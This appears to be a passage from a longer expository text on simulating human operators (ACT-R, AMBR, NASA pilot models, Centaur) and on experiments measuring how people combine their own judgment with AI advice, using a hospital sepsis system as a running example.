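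Lebiere, in *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications*, used ACT-R to simulate a person directing aircraft through a simplified airspace. Messages from pilots and neighbouring controllers appear in three text windows beside a radar screen. When a neighbouring controller asks the operator to accept an aircraft, the simulated operator does roughly this:

| Step | What the simulated operator does | Time |
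|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notices a new message and drops the current goal to look at it | About 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | Scans the window and finds the request | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | Tries to remember having already dealt with it | Depends on activation |
| 4 | Remembers nothing, so looks for a message showing that it is done | 0.5 seconds |
| 5 | Finds none, and clicks on "accept", the other controller, the aircraft and "send" | 4 seconds |
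| 6 | Stores the finished job as a new memory, which starts to fade | No extra time |

This takes a little over five seconds, plus the search of memory. If another message arrives during that time, the operator may switch to it and leave the first aircraft waiting. As Lebiere points out, an operator who misses a deadline has to deal with it immediately, and can miss the next one as a result. In step 3, an operator who recalls the wrong aircraft may skip a request that still needs an answer. A doctor working through a list of sepsis alerts could skip a patient in the same way.

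### When a simulated doctor stops checking

When several rules match, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility. Leiden and Best (2005), in *A Cross-Model Comparison of Human Performance Modeling Tools Applied to Aviation Safety*, give the formula for the version in use at the time:

U = P × G − C + noise

P is the probability that the rule will achieve the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the cost of using the rule. G and C are both measured in seconds of effort.

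Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor can approve the software's order at once, which takes 2 seconds and gives the right result 98% of the time, or read the notes first, which takes 20 seconds and always gives the right result. Without the noise, the simulated doctor reads the notes only if 0.02 × G is more than the extra 18 seconds. G, the value of getting the order right, must therefore be more than 900 seconds, or 15 minutes, of effort. If the software improves until only 1 order in 200 is wrong, G must be more than an hour.

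ACT-R can also learn P from experience, giving more weight to recent results. A wrong order would count as a success if the doctor never heard about the error. The model therefore predicts that doctors will check less as the software improves, and less still if nobody tells them about its errors. This account of complacency is more definite than the one Dekker and Hollnagel criticised as a folk model, and a trial could refute it. But the simulation doesn't supply a value for how much effort a correct order is worth to a real doctor at four in the morning, so researchers have to estimate it from data.

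### Other ways to simulate a person

Soar, another architecture, lets all the matching rules fire together to propose and compare possible actions, and then selects one. If the rules don't settle the choice, the program creates a subgoal to resolve it. Jones, Lebiere and Crossman observe that ACT-R and Soar have sometimes taken opposite extremes, while the human mind probably works in a more moderate way. Small differences in how a model simulates reasoning can change the timing and errors it predicts, so a designer who relies on one architecture also relies on its assumptions.

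A task-network model is simpler. The analyst draws a flowchart of tasks and enters a duration and perhaps a probability of error for each, and the computer runs the flowchart many times. The results can show where work will pile up on a busy night. But the error rates are inputs, as they are in THERP, so the model can't show that a new screen makes people forget more.

### Four models in one control room

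In 2000, the US Air Force Research Laboratory began testing rival architectures on the same work in a project called AMBR (agent-based modelling and behaviour representation). Lebiere's controller was one of four entries in the first round. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) lists the others as COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and EPIC-Soar.

People and models had 10, 7.5 or 5 minutes to deal with the same number of events. In one condition, they had to read text messages to find out which aircraft needed attention. In the other, the radar screen also coloured each aircraft according to the action it needed, such as green for accepting it. The comparison was therefore a small experiment in function allocation, because the coloured display identified each request and the action it called for, so the person only had to carry it out.

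BBN Technologies, which ran the comparison, gave the modellers one set of scenarios with people's results and withheld the results for a second set until the models had run on it. According to the summary in *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload* (Marshall and Bartels, 2005), the 16 participants did worse, responded more slowly and reported more effort without the colours, especially when they had less time. All four models showed the same trends.

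Those trends were easy to predict, so the size of the effects is a better test. The average penalty scores of Lebiere's model were close to people's in all six combinations of display and speed. The model had only 36 rules, and Lebiere estimated just two timings from the data, one second for a mouse action and half a second for a glance. The 48 simulated runs differed only by chance, yet they covered nearly the whole range of human scores in the text condition at medium speed, apart from two outliers. At the highest speed, the model's penalties were slightly too high.

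Lebiere doesn't say whether these results come from the scenarios the modellers had already seen. The second set of scenarios made the same kinds of demands as the first, so even a perfect score on it would only show that a model can handle a new sequence of aircraft. A designer usually wants to know how people will perform with a screen that nobody has used. Four architectures with different assumptions all matched the trends, so the trends can't show which assumptions are right.

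Lebiere's model also estimated workload, as the share of time the simulated operator spent acting or responding to an interruption. These estimates followed people's own ratings, but Marshall and Bartels report that an expert panel had doubts about the ratings. People may not be good at judging their own workload, and a rating given at the end may miss a stressful moment in the middle. Marshall and Bartels therefore repeated the experiment with 16 experienced video-game players, tracking their eyes. The players' ratings, the ACT-R estimates and a measure based on pupil size seemed to capture different aspects of workload. A forecast that a new screen will reduce workload is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how workload will be measured.

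*The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Pew, 2019) describes the third round, which had a more demanding test. Ninety people learned from feedback whether to let aircraft change altitude, based on fuel, size and turbulence. For some, only one of these factors mattered. Others had to learn a rule with exceptions, or had no rule and had to memorise every case. During each ten-minute trial, they also had 0, 12 or 16 aircraft to hand over to other controllers. The modellers received people's learning results while they were still building their models, so a good fit to those results would prove little. But they did not receive the results of a later test of how people applied what they had learned. Gluck and Pew introduce the results without reporting them, but the design would be a good one for a hospital to copy.

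Lebiere's model scans the windows in order but lets a new message interrupt, and later work at the same laboratory supports this feature. Stevens, Fisher and Klosterman used ACT-R to simulate people doing several tasks at once and varied how the model chose its next task. A mixture of planned and reactive switching matched people's behaviour better than either alone.

### Five explanations for a wrong turn

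NASA chose five teams, each with its own modelling tool, to simulate airline pilots. Their first task was to explain why pilots get lost while taxiing. In NASA's simulator, crews had landed at Chicago O'Hare in poor visibility and taxied to their gate. Leiden and Best report that crews using standard instruments made 12 major errors in 54 trials. *Human Performance Models of Pilot Behavior* (Foyle, Hooey and colleagues, 2005) reports that a new display system with a moving map, a head-up display and audible alerts eliminated these errors.

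The teams produced errors in different ways, which would suggest different remedies:

| Tool | Why the simulated pilot goes wrong | A remedy this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R (Rice and Illinois universities) | Has too little time to work out the turn and uses a rule of thumb | Announce turns earlier |
| ACT-R (Micro Analysis & Design and Carnegie Mellon) | Forgets a turn or remembers a different one | Keep the route in view |
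| Air MIDAS | Drops a task when too many compete, loses information from memory, or misunderstands the controller | Move other tasks away from taxiing |
| D-OMAR | Gets no prompt from a busy first officer and follows habit or expectation | Protect the first officer's time |
| A-SA | Loses track of the situation and falls back on a default | Make the important cues easier to see |

The Rice and Illinois team calculated its simulated pilot's error rate from two rules for choosing a turn. Across nine US airports, turning towards the gate was correct 80.7% of the time. A slightly slower rule, turning to reduce whichever distance to the gate was larger, was correct about 93% of the time. With 4.2 seconds to decide, the simulated pilot used each rule about half the time, so the probability of a wrong turn was 1 − (0.5 × 0.807 + 0.5 × 0.93), or about 13%. Experience gained elsewhere is less reliable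 at O'Hare, where the routes differ systematically from those at other airports, and a model would miss this if it represented only the pilot's mind.

A-SA (attention-situation awareness) represents how well the pilot understands the situation as a single number, SA, between 0 and 1. If the pilot doesn't recognise the right turn, a default such as "turn towards the terminal" may still be correct, with probability D. The probability of error is therefore (1 − SA) × (1 − D). If SA is 0.7 and D is 0.6, the pilot would make an error 12% of the time. The formula also shows why a pilot or a doctor can understand very little and still usually be right, as long as the defaults suit the environment.

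These models are better as explanations than as predictions. NASA had given the teams an analysis of the errors, so they knew what they were trying to reproduce. Leiden and Best note that modellers almost always have to set up circumstances in which an error can happen. The D-OMAR team, for example, kept the simulated first officer too busy to prompt the captain. To get a realistic error rate, a modeller has to know how often such circumstances arise, and usually has only a crude estimate. One explanation from the D-OMAR model was that habit had caused some of the wrong turns, and Foyle and colleagues report that a later look at the human data confirmed it. That is better evidence than a good fit, but 12 errors are too few to show which of the five explanations matters most.

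### Where pilots look when they get a new display

The second task was closer to what a designer needs. A synthetic vision system draws a clear picture of the terrain ahead even when the pilot can see only cloud. It also shows the speed, altitude and heading found on other displays, so the teams modelled how pilots would divide their attention. NASA supplied eye-tracking data from three pilots who made simulated approaches to Santa Barbara.

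The Rice and Illinois team adjusted its ACT-R model to fit one phase of the approach with the new display, and then compared its predictions with three other sets of results. Leiden and Best report how much of the variation the model explained:

| Phase and display | How often pilots looked at each display | Which display they looked at next |
|---|---|---|
| Second phase, new display (used for fitting) | 98% | 69% |
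| Second phase, old displays | 93% | 77% |
| First phase, old displays | 85% | 79% |
| First phase, new display | 68% | 42% |

The fit was worse on results the team had not used for fitting, and worst for the new display in a different phase. The high percentages in the middle column are also easier to get than they seem, because pilots had only a few places to look and spent most of their time on two of them. A model that gets those two roughly right will explain much of the variation. The order in which pilots looked at the displays was harder to predict.

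Other teams' results were also uneven. Air MIDAS explained 77% of the variation in an ordinary approach with the new display, but only 31% when the controller reassigned the runway late. A-SA explained 36% to 64% of the variation in the Santa Barbara data, and 70% to 86% in a richer data set from the University of Illinois. The tools can't be ranked by these figures, because the teams predicted different things for different parts of the flight.

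D-OMAR's results suggest that such models can help a designer compare displays. In one phase, the model predicted that adding the new display would cut pilots' time looking at the main flight display from 37% to 26%. The three pilots' average actually fell from 45% to 34%, so the model was 8 percentage points too low both times but predicted the change almost exactly. This is weak evidence, because the team had tuned the model's scanning to the Santa Barbara data, and one of the three pilots looked at the main display more after the change. But it fits Leiden and Best's general conclusion that models are better at comparing two cockpits than at establishing whether one is good enough.

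A simulation can also assume that people will use a system as its designers intended. The makers of the synthetic vision system did not intend pilots to fly by its speed and altitude readings, and the Air MIDAS team assumed that pilots wouldn't. Other teams let their simulated pilots use whichever reading was easiest to get. The Air MIDAS team concluded that the display would not harm safety, but this is less reassuring if real pilots do fly by those readings. A hospital's simulation would have the same problem if it assumed that doctors always read the reasons the software gives.

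Much of the work goes into simulating everything around the person. Some NASA teams spent 50% to 70% of their effort on the aircraft, its displays and the links to the model. The team from Micro Analysis & Design and Carnegie Mellon reduced this work by using IMPRINT, a task-network tool, for the aircraft and ACT-R only for the pilots. For the sepsis ward, a task network could generate patients, laboratory delays and phone calls, while ACT-R simulated the one doctor whose memory and attention matter most.

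### Simulating the work instead of the mind

Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh put most of the detail into the work. They list every action a job requires, assign each one to a person or a machine, run the simulation and score the allocation. Their paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), scores it on eight issues, which could mean the following on the sepsis ward:

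| Issue | What a hospital could measure |
|---|---|
| Workload | How many actions the doctor has to take, and how long they last |
| Stability of the work environment | How often work arrives that the doctor could not have anticipated |
| Mismatch between responsibility and authority | Orders the software sends but the doctor must answer for |
| Incoherent allocation | Closely linked jobs split between doctor and software |
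| Interruptive automation | Alerts that break into other work |
| Automation's boundary conditions | Time spent on patients the software was not built for |
| Limits on adaptation | Whether the doctor can work differently when rushed |
| Mission performance | Time from first signs to first dose |

Responsibility and authority are mismatched when, for example, the autopilot controls the speed but the pilot is responsible for it. The pilot then has to keep checking the speed, so the simulation adds monitoring to the pilot's work. On the ward, suppose a doctor takes 90 seconds to choose an antibiotic and there are 60 orders in a night. Letting the software choose seems to save 90 minutes. But if the doctor is still responsible and needs 40 seconds to check each order, it saves only 50 minutes and may also interrupt the doctor 60 times. A list of who does what would not include this checking,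 which is the kind of added work Dekker and Woods had in mind.

*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report to NASA, applied the same approach to an airliner descending to land. The simulation compared four allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual. It ran each with three of Hollnagel's modes of control, three limits on how much the pilot could do at once, and four scenarios: a normal descent, a late descent, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. This gave 144 combinations, far more than a team could test with real crews. The measures included how often the automation interrupted the pilot, how long the aircraft was more than 400 feet from its planned path and how many air traffic restrictions it violated.

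Separate scores make trade-offs visible, such as less work for the doctor but more interruptions, though the hospital still has to weigh them. The simulated pilot is also much simpler than a pilot modeled in ACT-R. The researchers set the control mode as an input, so the simulation can't predict when an allocation will cause someone to shift to a worse mode. It can count the checks a doctor has to make, but it can't predict how many errors the doctor will miss while making them. Johnson recommends validating the measures further and modeling the human in more detail.

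A designer can still use this kind of simulation early in a project, because it needs only a description of the work. If a division of tasks overloads even a simulated doctor who never forgets anything, the hospital can reject it without needing a theory of how memory works.

### A language model trained on people's choices

Both methods require someone to write down what the operator knows or does. Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to avoid this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Meta's language model Llama on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what a participant will do next from a description of the experiment and what has happened so far.

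Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted people's responses in experiments that differed from those in its training data. Binz and colleagues tested it on a familiar task with a new cover story, a task with an extra option, and logical reasoning, a subject its training data did not cover.

One of Centaur's successes was on the two-step task. A player makes a first choice, which usually leads to one of two places, and then a second choice there, which may bring a reward. Some players repeat a first choice that was followed by a reward. Others plan, taking into account whether that choice led to the reward by its usual route or by luck. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average error in predicting new players was 0.51, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability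 it gave to each actual choice. This means a typical probability of e^(−0.51), or 60%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. People's choices in such games are partly random, so no model could get close to 100%. When Centaur played the game itself, its runs also showed a human-like mixture of planning and repeating.

The same paper objects that Centaur contains no explicit mechanism for the planning it imitates. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a more general objection, calling Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". It argues that Centaur could probably learn any data with some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people, so a good fit does not show that it works like a mind. This argument is right about fit, but it doesn't account for Centaur's good predictions for experiments outside its training data.

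*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that Centaur is general. It describes every Centaur experiment as a sequence of text in which the model receives the text so far and supplies the next piece. On this description, a gambling game and a memory test are the same task for Centaur, though they make different demands on a person. Success on many experiments would then be weaker evidence for a general theory of the mind.

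Binz and colleagues answer the charge that Centaur predicts without explaining by arguing that good predictions can help researchers find explanations. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple model did not, and used them to improve the simple model. This is a sensible use of Centaur, but the explanation comes from the simpler model, so it doesn't show how Centaur makes its predictions.

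Prediction and explanation may also conflict less than this dispute suggests. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, modelled how people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their models first learn how a person simplifies each fact, then combine the results. For example, some people care only whether a patient has any dependents, so they would treat patients with one and three dependents alike. A model that simply added up points would favour the patient with three. The new models predicted choices at least as well as earlier ones, and a reader can see the rules they use. So far the method works only for choices between two options with a fixed list of features.

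A designer might not need an explanation if Centaur's predictions held up for a new system, but it is hard to know in advance whether they will. ACT-R gives a reason to expect some effects to carry over, since people forget on a ward as they do in a laboratory. However, its predictions for NASA's new display also became worse in a phase the team had not used for fitting. Centaur's training data are choices in psychology experiments, and the two critiques from 2026 also use laboratory games as examples. None of this shows how well Centaur would predict the behaviour of a doctor who is handling several patients, has worked with the software for months and is being paged while reading its reasons.

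A hospital could test this as AMBR tested its models, by recording Centaur's predictions before its own trial and withholding the doctors' results. It should score predictions about the software's incorrect orders separately. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and doctors approve all the correct orders and 5 of the wrong ones. A model that always predicts approval would be right about 985 of the 1,000 decisions, even though it predicts that doctors never catch an error.

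## Experiments on people who use machine advice

Researchers can measure how well doctors catch errors made by software without simulating what goes on in a doctor's head. They model the person as receiving evidence, perhaps with a machine's advice, and giving an answer that is right or wrong. This model can show whether a hospital does better with the doctor, the software or both, but it can't explain why a doctor missed an error, because it leaves out how the person gets from the evidence to the answer.

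### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes a judge who decides from unclear evidence whether something is there. On the ward, flagging a patient who has sepsis is a hit, failing to flag one is a miss, and flagging a patient who doesn't have it is a false alarm.

The judge's threshold is how much evidence it takes to raise a flag. A lower threshold gives more hits but also more false alarms. Sensitivity is how well the judge can tell the two groups of patients apart, wherever the threshold is. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the usual measure, called d′:

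d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A judge who only guesses has a d′ of 0.

Two groups of doctors could approve nearly every order for different reasons. Doctors who can't tell right orders from wrong ones need better information, while those who can tell but want very strong evidence before they object may only need different instructions.

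The best threshold depends on how common the illness is and how bad each error is. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should flag anyone whose chance of sepsis is above 1 in 20. Meyer and Kuchar report that people often adjust their thresholds too little when signals become more common or the consequences of errors change.

### Should a nurse review the flags?

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used these quantities to decide whether a person or a machine should do a detection task. The designer works out the expected value of each arrangement and hands the decision to the machine if its expected value is higher. If correct decisions cost nothing, this means choosing the arrangement with the lower expected cost:

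expected cost = (number of misses × cost of a miss) + (number of false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The software flags 40 of them, along with 95 healthy patients. A nurse then reviews the 135 flags and keeps 36 of the true ones and 19 of the false ones. The last two columns count costs in false alarms:

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 10 times as bad | Cost if a miss is 30 times as bad |
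|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10 | 95 | 195 | 395 |
| Nurse reviews the flags | 14 | 19 | 159 | 439 |

The nurse dismisses the flags of 80 patients, 4 of whom (1 in 20) are ill, so the review adds 4 misses and removes 76 false alarms. Leaving aside the nurse's time, the review is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 19 times (76/4) as bad as a false alarm.

A nurse in this role can't help the 10 ill patients the software never flagged. Checking the 865 unflagged patients just as accurately would find 9 of those 10 but raise 171 more false alarms. About 30% of flagged patients are ill, compared with about 1% of unflagged ones, so the nurse should use two thresholds and require an unflagged patient to look much worse before calling a doctor.

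The hospital could also reduce false alarms by making the software stricter. Assuming the same sensitivity and normally distributed evidence, a threshold that allowed only 19 false alarms would find about 26 of the 50 ill patients. After the nurse's review, 36 ill patients are still flagged, so the nurse is adding information, perhaps from seeing the patients, rather than just being more cautious.

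### When a pair beats both of its members

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. In the sepsis example, the software has a d′ of 2.12. The nurse keeps 90% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones, which happens to give the same d′. Together they find 72% of ill patients and flag 2% of the others, which gives a d′ of 2.64.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated how much such a pair can gain at best. If the person has sensitivity h and the aid has sensitivity a, the best the pair can do is approximately:

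√(h² + a² − 0.3ha)

For the nurse and the software, this is about 2.77, so they are already close to the limit. The gain is largest when the person and the aid are about equally good. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is 2 instead, the pair can reach only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing and can easily make the result worse by trusting the aid too little.

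These limits assume that the person and the aid make errors independently. If a doctor reads the same record as the software and is misled by the same missing test result, a second opinion helps much less. Even when their errors differ, somebody has to know which opinion to follow.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this into exact conditions for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a doctor always keeps an answer that the AI agrees with. The pair is then more accurate than either alone if and only if the final answer is right more than half the time when the doctor overrules the AI, and also more than half the time when the doctor gives way. Neither condition includes the overall accuracy of the doctor or the AI.

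People and current models make partly different errors. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared a version of GPT-5.1 with mostly early-career clinicians who rated psychiatric symptoms from videos. The researchers also simulated pairs of clinicians and used the model's rating when the two disagreed. In those cases, picking one clinician's rating at random was right 41% to 46% of the time, and the model's rating was right 11 to 27 percentage points more often. But no clinician had to decide whether to trust the model, because its rating replaced theirs.

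### What hundreds of experiments found

The first large test of complementarity, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered older systems. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. On average, a person and an AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

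The type of task made a statistically significant difference. When people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, pairs did better on average than either partner alone (g = 0.19), but this average came from only 34 results and could have been due to chance.

It mattered more who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, pairs beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. The AI was right 73% of the time in both:

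| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Signal detection theory offers a simpler one. If half the reviews were fake, 55% accuracy is barely better than guessing, so people had little information to add.

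Experiments with generative AI have produced a similar average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the others never measured the AI by itself. A hospital that tested doctors with and without the software, but never tested the software alone, would have the same gap in its data. The analysis also covered only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models are older than those a hospital would buy now.

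In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the idea of allocating functions rather than having both do the same job. The finding is tentative because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

Some pairs can still gain when pairs lose on average. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o's large lead over a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, also shrank dramatically when people worked with the models. A hospital that buys a better model may therefore gain less than it would expect from the models' scores when tested alone.

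### Learning when to trust the machine

Many of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers in that analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any conditions with such feedback.

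Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Pairs that received both explanations and feedback tended to beat the better partner (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero, while pairs that received explanations without feedback clearly did worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turns out to be true. This is plausible because a wrong diagnosis can come with convincing reasons, but none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Only 24 results came from pairs with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 from pairs with explanations alone.

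Night doctors may go home before the laboratory result arrives, so they would get little such feedback unless the hospital arranged it. For example, the hospital could send them a weekly list of the software's orders they approved or rejected, along with what later turned out to be right in each case. The list would also make the AI Act's requirement about awareness of automation bias more practical, because doctors would see their own errors instead of just a warning that people make them.

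### Letting the AI narrow the choice

Most of these experiments gave people an answer and let them accept or reject it. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) instead had an AI reduce the number of options. They recruited 1,600 people to play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 squares. At each step the player puts out one burning square, which affects where the fire can spread next.

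The AI scored every burning square, and the player could choose only from squares that scored close to the best one. The researchers varied how close the score had to be. At one extreme the player could choose any burning square, and at the other the AI in effect made the choice. The best setting should therefore do at least as well as either the player or the AI alone, provided there are enough games to find it.

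At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The AI was much better than unaided players, a situation in which pairs in the 2024 analysis usually did worse than the AI alone. Players didn't have to work out when to trust the AI, because it had already removed the choices it rated as poor.

The 2.3% margin is small. It may also be slightly overstated because the researchers tried 45 settings and reported the best, though several settings beat the AI. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single toy game may not represent real decisions.

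For the sepsis software, this would mean showing the doctor perhaps three suitable antibiotics (level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) and blocking the rest. If a patient mentions an allergy that isn't in the record, all three could be unsafe. The hospital would have to let doctors choose an antibiotic that isn't on the list, and the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would remain if they could.

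### Fast thinking, slow thinking and surrender

The experiments so far measure how good people's decisions are, but not how they reach them. Two-system accounts, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised, divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind called System 1 and a slow, deliberate kind called System 2. Suppose a drip and its stand cost 110 euros together, and the drip costs 100 euros more than the stand. The answer that comes to mind is that the stand costs 10 euros, but a little arithmetic shows that it costs 5. In many versions of the theory, System 2 checks System 1's answers but often accepts them.

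Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people now also use a "System 3", reasoning done by AI outside the brain. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. This differs from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

In the first of their three experiments, 359 people answered seven trick questions like the one about the drip. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on about half the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

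| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and correct | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the AI were also about 12 percentage points more confident in their answers, even though the AI was wrong around half the time.

The 80% figure overstates how much the AI misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind most easily, and people working alone got 54% of the questions wrong. Some of those who gave the AI's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it, and others may have thought carefully and still got it wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

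Whether surrender is a mistake also depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, access to an AI would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%, well below the 95% they would get by copying every answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) argues that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes excessive reliance hard to study.

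In one of the other two experiments, a limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate, whether or not they used the AI. In the other, people earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and also followed more of its correct answers. But they still followed more than half of the wrong ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

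The results show that people often take advice without catching its errors. They don't show that a model of the mind needs a third system, because a two-system account could also predict that System 2 will accept a fluent answer without checking it. Designers can make people more selective about the advice they take by giving them feedback and a reason to care.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* notes that Shaw and Nave measured whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they withheld judgment. It reports that AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A doctor on a ward who would have said "I don't know" might have phoned a colleague. If the software leads that doctor to give an answer instead, the patient may lose a second opinion, and a count of right and wrong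 diagnoses would not show why.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that makes people think before they can accept an answer. For example, the software might hide its diagnosis until the doctor has entered their own. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, *To trust or to think*, which found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

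Campagner and colleagues used data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was real in the studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, and simulated in the others.

| Task | Clinicians' first answers correct | AI correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
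| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Advice improved the clinicians' answers in every study, but the final answers were better than both the clinicians' unaided answers and the AI's only in the last three. As in the 2024 analysis, those were the tasks on which people did better than the AI before getting advice.

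Campagner and colleagues' counts for the other four studies suggest that clinicians lost mostly by rejecting good advice, not by deferring to the AI too much. Clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer 66% of the time, while those who were right when the AI was wrong gave up their answer only 14% of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead describe these studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's efforts to correct it.

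This suggests that thinking first may protect people against wrong advice but also make them less willing to correct their own mistakes. The data can't confirm this, because none of the clinicians saw the advice first. Some of the improvement may also come from looking at the case a second time. In the colitis study, more than half of the net gain came from cases in which the doctor changed an answer that the AI had agreed with.

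It is still unclear whether people should make their own judgment before or after seeing a machine's advice. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. A hospital could randomly assign some doctors to enter a diagnosis before seeing the software's, then count how often they accept wrong advice and reject right advice.

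### Are people unsuited to supervising AI?

Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* that people are not suited to supervising AI, or to evaluating its recommendations and taking responsibility for them. Their paper comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. Their reasons are that AI's remaining errors become harder for people to notice as it improves, and that a supervisor has to judge a system that uses more data than a person can process and a model the person doesn't understand. They think a better display can't fix this because the role itself is impossible.

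Some of the evidence supports them. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the wrong machine answers they consulted. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from this effect.

Supervision also gets harder as software improves for a statistical reason, even if the errors don't become more subtle. Suppose a doctor rejects 80% of the software's wrong orders and 5% of its right ones. If 200 of 1,000 orders are wrong, the doctor stops 160 wrong orders and 40 right ones. If the software improves until only 20 are wrong, the same doctor stops 16 wrong orders and 49 right ones. Most of the doctor's objections are now mistakes, although the doctor is no less skilled or attentive. Supervision may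 still be worthwhile if rejecting a right order only causes a short delay, but it is much less valuable than before.

But the general conclusion goes too far. A supervisor can catch some of the software's errors without understanding how it works. The nurse in the sepsis example improves the result by having different information, and would do so even without knowing anything about the software's workings. In the X-ray study, clinicians kept their answer in 45 of the 50 cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong, and accepted the AI's correction in 38 of the 47 cases in which the reverse was true. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that people make poor supervisors when they have just the information the AI has, rarely learn whether it was right, and are worse at the task than it is. All three conditions could apply to a night doctor who approves orders from a screen.

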